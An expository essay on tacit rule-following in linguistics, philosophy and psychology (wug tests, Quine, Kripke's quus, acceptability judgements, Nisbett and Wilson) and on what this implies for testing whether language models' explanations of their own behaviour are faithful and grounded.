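# Tacit rule-following and whether language models can explain their own behaviour

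## What does it mean to follow a rule that one cannot state?

A tacit rule is one that shapes what people do even though they cannot state it. The standard examples come from grammar. English speakers form the regular plural with an s sound in *cats*, a z sound in *dogs* and an extra syllable in *buses*, depending on the last sound of the noun. Nouns that end in a hissing or buzzing sound, like *bus*, *bush*, *church* or *judge*, take the extra syllable. Other nouns take s if they end in a voiceless consonant (one made without vibrating the vocal cords, such as p, t, k or f) and z otherwise. Native speakers rarely get this wrong, but few who have never studied phonetics could state the rule. Many would deny that *dogs* ends in a z sound, because it is spelled with an s.

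The same puzzle now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can write grammatical English, pick one job applicant over another or solve an equation, and when a user asks why, it can produce a fluent paragraph of reasons. Those reasons may have nothing to do with what happened inside the model. Researchers need experiments to find out, and the ideas for these experiments come largely from older work on people.

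### The wug test

A child who says *witches* may have memorised the word. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), the psychologist Jean Berko avoided this problem by inventing nouns that no child could have heard. She showed each child a drawing of a birdlike creature, called it a wug, then pointed to a drawing of two and had the child finish a sentence about them. Her 27 picture cards also covered past tenses, possessives and a few other forms. Nineteen preschoolers aged four and five and 61 first-graders took the full test, and Berko judged their answers against those of 12 college graduates.

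Ninety-one percent of the children said *wugs*, and they did nearly as well on other nouns that take a plain s or z. They did badly on nouns that need an extra syllable. Only 36% could turn *tass* into *tasses*, and 28% could turn *niz* into *nizzes*, although 91% produced the real word *glasses*. The usual mistake was to leave the noun unchanged, and 62% said "one tass, two tass" with complete confidence. Berko concluded that the children had a simpler rule than adults do, which was to add a hissing sound unless the word already ends in one. The errors are better evidence for this than the successes. If the children had only memorised words, they should have refused to answer or guessed at random, but they did neither.

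A child's plural of *wug* does not show how much of the rule the child knows. English does not allow an s sound right after a g at the end of a word, so a child who knew only "add some kind of hiss" would still say z. Berko therefore included nouns such as *lun* and *cra*, where a speaker could pronounce either ending (compare *hens* and *hence*). No child chose s. These results still fit two descriptions of the children's rule. The children may have added s after voiceless sounds and z after the rest, or they may have always added z, which the ordinary habits of English pronunciation turned into s after a k or a t. Both descriptions predict the same plurals. Berko remarked that it would be interesting to ask a child "how do you make the plural?", but did not pursue the question.

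Researchers have since given wug tests to language models. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), people and models had to supply plurals for 30 invented words in each of several languages. The number of people who speak a language predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did, which hints that exposure matters more than the difficulty of the rule.

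A pass shows that the answer did not come from memory of that word. It does not show that a rule is stored, because a speaker could also reach *wugs* by analogy with *bugs*, *rugs* and *mugs*. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on GPT-J, an early open model. The researchers made up adjectives such as *pepulative* and checked whether the model preferred a noun in *-ity* or in *-ness*. They then compared its preferences with those of two kinds of program, one that learns explicit rules and one that works by similarity to stored examples, and their conclusion favoured analogy.

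### Judging, predicting, explaining

An investigator can ask a speaker for a judgement ("Is *two wugs* right?"), a prediction ("What would you say if you saw two of them?") or an explanation ("What rule did you use?").

The speaker can judge a phrase just by hearing it and noticing whether it sounds wrong. She can predict what she would say by trying the phrase out silently and reporting the result. She can do both without knowing how she chose the ending, but she needs that knowledge to explain her choice, and trying the phrase again won't supply it. She could run through a dozen nouns in her head and work out the pattern, but then she would be doing what a linguist would do with a recording of her speech.

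People sometimes offer explanations even when they cannot state the rule they follow. Berko's study contains a few loosely parallel examples. She asked the children why certain compound words have the names they have, which is a question about the origins of words and not about the children's own rules. The children used the words without trouble, but only 13% of their answers took account of both parts of the word. One child thought that breakfast is the meal one has to eat fast before school. Another said that a handkerchief is a thing you hold in your hand while you go "kerchoo", and one of the college graduates gave the same explanation.

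Berko's remark about *stopped* is a closer example. Many adults feel that they are adding a d sound when they actually pronounce a t. The spelling may have misled them, but Berko also allowed that they might really add a d in some psychological sense, which then becomes a t when they speak. In that case, the speakers are right about the process that produces the sound, even though they misidentify the sound itself.

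### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Berko's two descriptions of the plural are an instance of a general problem, which the philosopher W. V. Quine put in its usual form in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). Quine imagined two grammars of English, one modelled on Latin and one by the Danish linguist Jespersen, that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the Latin-style grammar, boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. Quine wrote that fitting is a matter of true description and guiding a matter of cause and effect. A falling stone fits the law of gravity without being guided by it. Similarly, the cyclist in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* fits equations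 she has never seen when she rounds a corner.

Quine held that a rule guides someone only if they know it and can state it. By that standard, no rule guides how a native speaker forms plurals. Noam Chomsky and his followers believed in an intermediate kind of rule, which speakers heed without being able to put it into words. Quine objected that nobody had explained what would count as evidence for such rules. If two grammars allow the same sentences, no list of acceptable sentences will show which one a speaker has in mind. Asking the speaker does not help either. An investigator who asks whether the phrase ABC divides into AB and C or into A and BC has no independent idea of what would make either answer correct. Quine did allow that speakers might accept some transformations of a sentence and resist others, which could favour one grammar.

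The in-between notion is the useful one for studying language models. In this sense, a rule guides behaviour if something inside the speaker or model encodes the rule and helps cause the behaviour, whether or not the speaker or model can state it. This keeps Quine's causal requirement but drops his requirement that the speaker be able to state the rule. It is close to what philosophers call tacit knowledge, which Martin Davies defined partly as inaccessible to the knower's consciousness. Quine's worry about evidence is also weaker for models, because researchers can read and change the numbers inside them, which nobody could do to the Danish schoolboys. Some of the worry remains, because researchers still have to decide what makes a pattern of numbers encode one rule rather than a similar one.

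### Plus and quus

Quine's two grammars agree on every sentence. Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, considered rules that do disagree, but only on cases that have not come up yet. His starting point was Wittgenstein's paradox that any course of action can be made out to accord with a rule, and so no rule could determine one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out the example that made the argument famous. Take someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and define a function called quus:

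x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 56 and 57 | 113 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every sum this person has ever done fits both plus and quus. Now she adds 68 and 57 and answers 125. A sceptic says she is wrong, because by "plus" she always meant quus, so the answer consistent with her past practice is 5. The claim is absurd, but her past answers do not refute it, so the question is what other fact about her does. The problem does not depend on the number 57, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out, there will always be some number that a given person has never dealt with.

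Kripke's sceptic has three objections to the natural reply that she meant plus because she was disposed to say 125 all along. First, her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for her to take in during a lifetime, and a variant of quus could differ from plus only for those numbers. Second, the reply leaves no room for systematic mistakes. If someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6, we want to say that she is adding badly, but if her dispositions settle her meaning, she is flawlessly computing some other function. Third, facts about what she is disposed to say don't establish what she ought to say, which is what a rule fixes.

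In the solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein, we count someone as meaning addition by "plus" because their answers agree with ours often enough. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this idea to machines. A machine may produce output that matches arithmetic, but on this view it does not follow the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can correct you and ask you to justify yourself.

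If that is right, "the rule the model follows" is an imprecise phrase, but experiments can still be useful without a more precise one. They can test whether a mechanism encodes plus or a particular rival that somebody has reason to suspect, such as a table of memorised sums or a shortcut that fails on long numbers. The sceptic is right that no experiment will rule out every conceivable rival.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) ran tests of this kind on ten open models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. One test gave the models an explicit procedure for addition (add the last digits and the carry, write down the result digit, drop the last digits, repeat) and asked for every intermediate state as well as the sum. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 sums out of 100 right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. At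 35 digits, it got only 39% of the sums right. A single slip in writing out an intermediate state counts as a failure, so the other 66 correct sums need not all have come from a different method. Still, a good share of the answers fitted the rule without coming from the written procedure. These models are far weaker than the best of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do, but the distinction between getting the right answer and applying the rule correctly still applies.

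### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign *all* a probability of 0.44 and *the* 0.33. To generate text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

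A forward pass is a single calculation of the probabilities for the next token from the text so far. The model is a large network of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers, and the pass uses two kinds of numbers. Parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, are settings learned in training that stay the same from one text to the next. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes for the current text.

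In pretraining, developers adjust a language model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning that uses many questions and requests paired with good responses. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a model can answer questions because answers are probable continuations of questions.

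Suppose a user asks such a model for the plural of *wug*, and it writes *wugs*. (A text-only model never has to choose between the s sound of *cats* and the z sound of *dogs*, because both are spelled with the same letter. Its nearest equivalent is the choice between *-s* and *-es*.) The user then asks why. The question is added to the end of the text, and the model produces an explanation one token at a time, just as it produced *wugs*. It has no separate record of how it produced the first answer. Because the training text contains many grammar lessons, the textbook rule for plurals is a likely continuation regardless of how the network arrived at *wugs*.

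A model's explanation of its answer may reflect the computation that produced the answer. When the network processes later tokens, it can use activations from earlier ones, so it may have access to some trace of how the answer arose. Researchers have to find out case by case whether models use that trace.

### Plausible, accurate, faithful, grounded

A self-explanation is an explanation a model gives of its own behaviour after the fact, when someone asks. It can be good or bad in four separate ways.

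An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it states the factors or steps that produced the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to stop conflating the two. A self-explanation is *accurate* if it matches how the model behaves, and *grounded* if the process or state it describes helped cause the report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests for grounding by asking whether the description would have changed if the internal state had been different. His example of a true but ungrounded report is a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". This is correct, but the model may say it because training taught it those words, without inspecting its own architecture.

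An invented case shows how the four can differ. A housing office uses a language model to mark incoming letters as urgent. Letters with the phrase "final notice" always carry a reference code that starts with FN, because one template prints both. Of the two, only the code affects whether the model marks a letter as urgent. A caseworker asks the model why it marked a certain letter.

| Reply | Plausible | Accurate | Faithful | Grounded |
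|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The writer is in distress" | yes | no | no | no |
| "It contains the phrase 'final notice'" | yes | yes | no | no |
| "It has an FN code", copied from a manual in the model's instructions | no | yes | yes | no |
| "It has an FN code", produced because the model detected the code | no | yes | yes | yes |

The caseworker can check accuracy by going through the pile of marked letters. This will show that the reply about distress is inaccurate, since plenty of desperate letters carry no code. It will not distinguish the phrase from the code, because the two always occur together. The office is in the same position as the person who has never added a number above 56. To test faithfulness, someone has to make up letters that would never arrive in the post, with only the phrase or only the code. Once those letters are in the pile, the reply about the phrase is no longer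 accurate either. Accuracy is always measured over some range of cases, and a wider range is a harder test.

Testing for grounding requires a different intervention. The last two replies in the table are identical, so reading them can't distinguish them. Someone has to change the model so that it reacts to another feature, leave the manual unchanged, and ask again. A grounded report can still be wrong, just as a thermometer can respond to the temperature but read three degrees high.

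The caseworker would judge the first two replies best. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human raters in general cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that the way language models are trained makes their self-explanations plausible by default, so how convincing an explanation sounds is almost no evidence of whether it is faithful.

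Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the computation leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the explanation and the model disagree. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and set of inputs. Even that is hard to measure, because researchers can't observe a model's real reasons directly and have to rely on indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so the result can change with the task and the model.

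## What do linguists learn, and fail to learn, by asking speakers?

Quine complained that nobody had explained what would count as evidence for a rule that guides speakers even though they cannot state it. The linguists he was criticising had a partial answer, which was to collect speakers' reactions to sentences and ignore most of the speakers' explanations for them.

Chomsky (1965) wrote in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* that every speaker has "mastered and internalized" a generative grammar, an explicit system of rules that assigns structures to the sentences of the language. Speakers need not be aware of these rules and may be unable to become aware of them, and what they report about their own knowledge may be wrong. Chomsky compared the linguist's job to the study of vision. A theory of vision is meant to explain what people see and the mechanisms responsible, rather than what they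 say about what they see and why. He added that people's statements can still be useful, even compelling, evidence for such a theory. It is difficult to work out which statements provide that evidence.

### Three rules to try

English speakers say *a brown Swiss cow* and balk at *a Swiss brown cow*. If someone asks them for the rule, many will say that there isn't one and that adjectives can go in any order, which contradicts their own usage. People who have taught English as a foreign language may offer a more accurate answer, that the order is opinion, size, age, shape, colour, origin, material. This list gives the right order for *a brown Swiss cow* and *a lovely little old house*, but it puts opinion before size, so it wrongly gives *the bad big wolf* instead of *the big bad wolf*.

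Speakers can shorten *Who do you want to visit?* to *Who do you wanna visit?*, but most reject *Who do you wanna win?* as a version of *Who do you want to win?*, however fast they talk. The obvious rule, that *wanna* is *want to* said fast, doesn't explain this difference. Linguists usually explain it by looking at the answers. In *I want to visit Ann*, *want* and *to* are next to each other, but in *I want Ann to win*, *Ann* stands between them. The question about winning has *who* at the front, and the silent gap where *Ann* would be still seems to keep *want* and *to* apart. Few speakers would think of such a gap unprompted.

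A sentence can sound wrong even when its meaning is clear. Scott-Phillips's *Why Do Humans Have Linguistic Intuition?* gives the example *I don't want going to the cinema*. Yet when a sentence sounds wrong, people often say that it doesn't make sense.

Speakers can also overlook what their language allows. In *What Every Speaker Knows* (1971), the philosopher Stephen Stich discusses Chomsky's example *I had a book stolen*, which has three meanings. Most people notice only the one in which a thief took the speaker's book. The sentence can also mean that the speaker hired someone to steal a book, or that the speaker had almost finished stealing one when something went wrong (compare *I had the race won*). Chomsky held that pointing out these meanings only helps English speakers notice what they already grasped, and teaches them nothing new about English.

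### How linguists ask

Linguists therefore ask about sentences and work out the rules themselves. In fieldwork, as Stich describes it, they offer a few examples of "something you could say" and ask whether other strings of words belong with them. The speaker can answer without knowing what grammar is. Where possible, the strings form a minimal pair, meaning they differ in only one relevant way. Gross's *Linguistic Judgments As Evidence* gives the example of *There are three green books on the table* and *There are green three books on the table*. Both contain the same words, so vocabulary cannot explain why people accept the first and reject the second.

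In formal experiments, dozens or hundreds of people judge such sentences. They may rate each sentence from 1 to 7. In magnitude estimation, they score each sentence relative to a reference sentence with a score of 100, so one that seems twice as good gets 200. People can do this for the brightness of a light, but they do not seem able to judge ratios of acceptability, perhaps because they have no clear idea of zero acceptability. They appear to treat the task as an ordinary rating scale. In a forced choice, participants pick the better sentence in a pair. This reveals less about how bad a sentence is, but it is very sensitive. Gross reports that 11 participants are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a strong contrast.

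Linguists can also study a form without asking speakers to judge it. In a production task such as Berko's wug test, the investigator creates a situation in which the speaker has to use the form being studied. Researchers can also record ordinary conversation and search it for the form. Recordings show what people say when nobody has set them a task. But a form may be missing from them because it is rare, because the topic never came up or because it is ungrammatical, and a linguist has to ask speakers to find out which.

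### Why the verdict is data and the theory is not

Speakers accept *I wonder who saw what* and reject *I wonder what who saw*. A linguist might say that the second sentence violates the Superiority condition, a proposed limit on which question word can go to the front when there are two. This is also a judgement about the sentence, but Gross points out that linguists use it to explain the data, so they cannot count it as data. The same goes for a layperson's claim that the sentence makes no sense.

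Speakers' judgments about sentences and their statements of rules differ in what causes them. Schütze and Sprouse (2011) treat acceptability as a percept, like brightness or pain. Nobody can measure a percept directly, so experimenters ask people to report it and then try to explain the report. Someone who says a light is bright is a good authority on how it looks, but not on what happened in the retina. Similarly, a report that a sentence sounds bad is grounded, because the bad impression causes the report. A stated rule would be grounded only if the rule inside the speaker caused the statement, and people's answers about cows and *wanna* suggest that it usually doesn't.

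Around 1900, several psychology laboratories used introspection to look for the smallest elements of sensation and to find out whether people can think without mental images, but they never reached agreement. Gross argues that the imageless-thought researchers were asking about mental processes, to which people have no reliable access, whereas linguists ask for the product of a process and infer the process themselves. Vision scientists do the same, sometimes with tiny samples. Burr and Ross's much-cited 2008 experiment on how people perceive the number of things in front of them had four subjects, two of whom were Burr and Ross. Nobody has disputed the data, because readers can look at the figures and experience the effect themselves.

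A speaker's verdict on a sentence is still only indirect evidence about the grammar. Most linguists consider *The rat the cat the dog chased bit died* grammatical, but almost everyone rejects it, probably because it overloads memory. *More people have been to Russia than I have* sounds fine until people try to say what it means. For this reason, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, hold that people cannot make "grammaticality judgments". People can judge how acceptable a sentence seems, which depends on grammar and several other things.

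Not everyone agrees that speakers' verdicts come from an internal grammar. The philosopher Michael Devitt thinks they express general knowledge picked up over years of immersion in a language. Scott-Phillips suggests that people may have no faculty for detecting ungrammaticality. Listeners assume that anything said to them is worth the effort of interpreting, and he hypothesizes that a sentence sounds odd when it could not possibly meet that expectation. If Devitt is right, a speaker's verdict is more like an experienced observer's opinion than a symptom of the rule. It would still need explaining, but it would be less direct evidence of what is inside the speaker.

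### Do the verdicts hold up?

Published judgements often come from one person, the linguist arguing for the theory. Critics have long suspected that such judgements are biased towards the theory. Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, tested all 469 US English data points from a popular textbook on 440 people recruited as naive participants. At most 2% of the data points failed to replicate.

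Textbook examples tend to be clear, so the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, where syntacticians publish new claims, provides a harder test. Sprouse and colleagues randomly selected 150 pairs of sentences from its 2001 to 2010 issues, each with one sentence marked as bad or doubtful and a better counterpart. They used eight versions of every pair so that the result would not depend on one choice of words, and recruited 936 people online, 312 for each of three tasks. One pair turned out to be a duplicate, which left 149. In the forced-choice task, the results for 141 pairs matched the published judgement. Three pairs showed no clear difference, one showed a weak preference in the published direction, and in four the participants significantly preferred the sentence that the linguist had marked as worse. The study's main estimate is therefore 95% agreement, with a margin of error of a little over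 five percentage points. Other combinations of task and statistical test gave figures between 85% and 99%.

Linguists and laypeople could agree and still be wrong because, as Sprouse and colleagues stress, something other than grammar could mislead both groups in the same way. Their sample covered only the simplest kind of judgement, which made up about half of the journal's English data. It left out, among other things, judgements about what a sentence can mean and whom a pronoun can refer to.

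The high average is also partly due to easy cases. Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, note that the textbook's contrasts included *The bear snuffled* and *The bear snuffleds*, which nobody would get wrong. As native speakers of Hebrew and Japanese, they picked 14 published contrasts in each language that sounded doubtful to them and tested these on 76 Hebrew speakers and 98 Japanese speakers. Half of the Hebrew contrasts and a third of the Japanese ones failed to replicate. Because they chose doubtful examples, these figures are not error rates for the two literatures, but they do show that bad judgements get published and that a sceptical native speaker can often spot them. Linzen and Oseki suspect that English fares better partly because far more linguists know it well enough to challenge a bad judgement.

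### People who deny what they say

These experiments asked people how sentences sound. People are less reliable when asked whether they use a form themselves. In New York in the 1960s, the sociolinguist William Labov recorded people talking and also asked them which of several pronunciations was closest to their own. Many who usually dropped the r in words like *car* said they pronounced it, as speakers with the prestigious accent of the time did.

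In Philadelphia, some people use *anymore* to mean "nowadays", as in *He smokes a lot anymore*. Labov met people there who rejected such sentences, and sometimes said they had never heard one, but used them in conversation. One man denied it very convincingly, but Labov later overheard him using *anymore* this way to complain about a television show. Labov and his colleagues also found New Yorkers who said that *source* and *sauce* sounded the same, although recordings showed a slight but consistent difference in how they pronounced the two words.

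Social pressure probably explains why the New Yorkers misreported their r's, since they seem to have reported the pronunciation they were aiming at. It is a less obvious explanation for *source* and *sauce*, where the speakers had little to be embarrassed about and seem not to have heard the difference. In either case, a speaker who predicts her own speech by trying a phrase out silently may be misled.

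Schooling makes this worse. In *Rules of Grammar*, Pullum discusses *I don't want no onions*, which is normal in dialects that together probably have half a billion speakers. Someone whose teachers condemned the double negative might reject that sentence in an interview and then use it to order a hot dog. Other people can recite the rule against split infinitives but regularly break it, which shows that people can state some rules that do not guide them. In 1930, the grammarian George Curme filled several pages with split infinitives from literature. He thought prominent authors used them more freely than minor ones, who feared criticism.

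### Does the speaker know the grammar?

Chomsky described a grammar as something that speakers know. Stich argued that speakers as such know "nothing, or at least nothing interesting" about it. He accepted that they know how to speak, but denied that they know any facts about the rules or about which sentences are grammatical.

Stich's argument about the rules starts from ordinary knowledge, which people can usually state, or at least recognise when someone else states it. But most speakers cannot recognise a correct rule of syntax, and some could never understand one. Stich compared the speaker to a projectile, which fits the laws of ballistics as Quine's stone fits the law of gravity. Crediting the projectile with tacit knowledge of those laws would be absurd, because it would explain nothing further, and he thought the same was true of crediting speakers with tacit knowledge of grammar.

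Stich considered two defences of the view that speakers tacitly know the rules of their grammar. Thomas Nagel compared grammar to psychoanalysis, where patients may deny a feeling for years and then recognise it in themselves. He thought speakers have a similar experience when they read an accurate statement of a rule they have always followed. Stich replied that anyone who has studied modern syntax knows that speakers don't have this experience. Jerry Fodor proposed that if the best simulation of what a creature does follows certain steps, the creature tacitly knows those steps. Stich answered that rules of grammar are not steps for doing anything. Many procedures could recognise the same set of sentences, and some of them would not use the grammar's rules. Chomsky had insisted that a generative grammar is not a model of how a speaker or hearer proceeds.

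As for knowledge about particular sentences, Stich imagined a Bedouin who always finds his way from an oasis to a village but has never heard of compass points. He knows that one turns *this way* at the dry riverbed, but not that the route turns thirty degrees there. Similarly, a speaker may know that one string of words sounds like certain others without knowing that it is grammatical. Stich added that she learns of the resemblance only when she hears the string, as a drinker learns how a wine tastes by tasting it. He admitted that he was more convinced of this than his arguments justified. Still, his claim fits the view that acceptability is a percept, and linguists can accept it without giving up any data.

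The comparison with the projectile is less convincing. Nothing inside a projectile encodes the laws of motion, but something inside a speaker might encode a rule, and how we use the word "know" cannot settle whether it does. Chomsky later offered the word "cognize" to readers who objected to "know". Experiments on the question have had mixed results. Early psycholinguists tried and failed to show that people take longer to process sentences that the grammar derives in more steps. Laurie Stowe had more success in 1986, when she measured how long people spent on each word of sentences such as *My brother wanted to know who Ruth will bring us home to at Christmas*. Readers slowed down at *us*, apparently because they had already taken *who* as the object of *bring*. They did not slow down at similar points inside phrases where English grammar does not let a question word belong. Her readers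 were therefore sensitive to a constraint that few of them could have stated, and they showed this without being asked to judge the sentences. This is some evidence that the constraint guides readers, though it does not show that they store it in the form that linguists give it.

### What kind of rule is it?

Pullum has doubts about the word "rule". People can follow, break, waive or enforce an ordinary rule, because it defines what is correct. The formulas that linguists call rules do not work like this. One of the most familiar, "Sentence → NP VP", allows a linguist building a sentence to replace the symbol *Sentence* with a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. It does not mean that all English sentences consist of a subject and then a predicate, because the same grammar may contain another formula that allows *Wow!* and another that allows *After that came a plague of locusts*. Only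 the whole collection of formulas defines the language, and no formula has any consequences by itself. If speakers had a grammar of this kind in their heads, they might have no separate item to report when asked for "the rule" about *wanna*.

Pullum's other doubt, which comes from Kripke, is that a grammar in the brain is just a fact about that brain and cannot make a sentence correct or incorrect. He imagines someone writing that Watergate was a disaster from which Nixon's second term would never recover from. A reader might understand this and miss the extra *from*. A complete account of both brains would explain why the writer made the slip and why the reader missed it, but Pullum cannot see how it would explain why the sentence is wrong. Chomsky replied to Kripke that the rules of someone's language imply nothing about what that person ought to do. Pullum accepts this, since a comedian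 or a spy may have good reasons to speak bad English. But he thinks grammars still define correctness, as the rules of chess define legal moves without obliging anyone to keep playing.

Pullum would replace the formulas with constraints, which are statements that are true or false of a sentence's structure, such as "the verb comes before its object". A sentence can break one constraint and satisfy the rest. George W. Bush's *Is our children learning?* breaks only the one about agreement, which is why everyone understood it. Constraints can also clash, as in *Either I or my brother ... responsible*, where none of *am*, *is* and *are* sounds quite right. A generative grammar has to either produce each version or exclude it, so it cannot represent the clash.

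A tacit rule does not have to make anything right or wrong, so the dispute about correctness does little to weaken the idea. Tacit rules are also better understood as constraints than as formulas, because researchers can test for constraints one at a time.

### Linguists and their own language

Trained linguists can state rules of their native language. An experienced syntactician might hear *I wonder what who saw* and immediately name the Superiority condition. Gross doubts that this speed would make the label better evidence. He also warns that linguists who serve as their own subjects may confuse what they hear with what their theory predicts. The journal replication is somewhat reassuring, because laypeople's judgments reversed very few of the contrasts.

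Suppose an English-speaking linguist wants to find the rule for *wanna*. She notices that *Who do you wanna win?* sounds bad and guesses that the verb *win* is to blame. But *I wanna win* sounds fine, so she drops that idea. She then tries *Who do you want to succeed?*, which can mean either "Whose job do you hope to take over?" or "Who do you hope will do well?" When she changes *want to* to *wanna*, only the first meaning remains. The words are the same on both readings, so the explanation must be structural, and she settles on the gap between *want* and *to*. She found the rule by making guesses, working out what they predicted and listening to more sentences, rather than by looking inward.

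## How well do people explain their own behaviour?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. People asked why they took a job or walked out of a film usually answer straight away, and it feels to them like remembering. According to Nisbett and Wilson, they are actually working out what would plausibly cause a choice like that. Nearly thirty years later, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, still called the article's legacy mixed.

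### Stockings, cords and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson ran what looked like a consumer survey in shops, asking passers-by which of several garments was the best quality. In one version, 378 people compared four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. In both, people favoured the garment furthest to the right, and they chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said it hadn't, and many looked as if they thought the interviewer might be mad.

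Nisbett and Wilson found this result by accident while trying to influence people with the smell of the garments, which had no effect. They suspected that shoppers look along a table from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen everything. The stockings are the better evidence, because a shopper who praised the knit of the last pair cannot have been responding to a better knit. But if seeing a pair last makes it look finer, she may still have been right that the knit *seemed* better to her. Her explanation would then name a real cause but omit the effect of position.

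The psychologist Norman Maier published another case in 1931. He hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory full of poles, clamps and pliers, and told people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People soon found solutions such as lengthening a cord with an extension lead, and each time Maier told them to find a different one. Once they had been stuck for several minutes, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other.

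Maier then asked how they had got the idea. Answers like "It just dawned on me" were common, and a psychology professor described a vision of monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Even they may not have been remembering what helped them. Before giving the useful hint, Maier had shown some people a useless one, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

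In the word-priming study, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some had learned the pair *ocean–moon*, which Nisbett and Wilson hoped would bring the brand Tide to mind. Eight such prompts raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

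Some of those reasons may have been true. If 10% of students name Tide without a prompt and 20% name it with one, about half of those who name it after the prompt would have named it anyway. But the students did not know which half they were in. When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly whether the pairs could have had an effect, about a third said yes, but these answers bore little relation to the real effects. Nobody reported an influence for one expected answer, while for another, 2.44 times as many students reported an influence as the pair had probably influenced.

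### What the observers guessed

These mistakes could just mean that introspection sometimes fails. Nisbett and Wilson's main argument depends on a comparison with observers who had not taken part in the word study and so had nothing to introspect about. They described the study to these observers and asked how likely each word pair was to affect each answer. The observers' estimates tended to agree with the students' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects.

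Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, made the same comparison in more detail. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file mentioned that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and said how these five factors had influenced each rating. The researchers measured the real effect of each factor by comparing ratings with and without it. Observers, who read no file, answered questions such as how much more they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

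| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers guessed just as well. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. It is common knowledge that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent. On the other three ratings, the readers and observers did about equally badly.

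Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups used the same common theories about what causes what. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties. He may then check his memory for guests he strongly disliked, and that check is his only advantage over a stranger. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. This is a test for privileged access, a way of knowing one's own workings that outsiders lack. Researchers have since applied the test to language models.

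The correlations in the table are weaker evidence than they seem. Each is based on only five pairs of figures, one pair for each detail, and each figure is a group average. If the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, and both reported this correctly, their effects would cancel out in the average, and so would their reports. In 1978, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected to the statistical tests, reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

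*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects to using observers at all. Agreement between observers and participants does not show that they reached their answers in the same way. A participant who could tell that the academic record had raised the rating she gave would also agree with the observers. This is a good reply for the intelligence ratings, but it works less well where both groups were wrong, since access to one's own mind should not produce the same errors as a stranger's guess.

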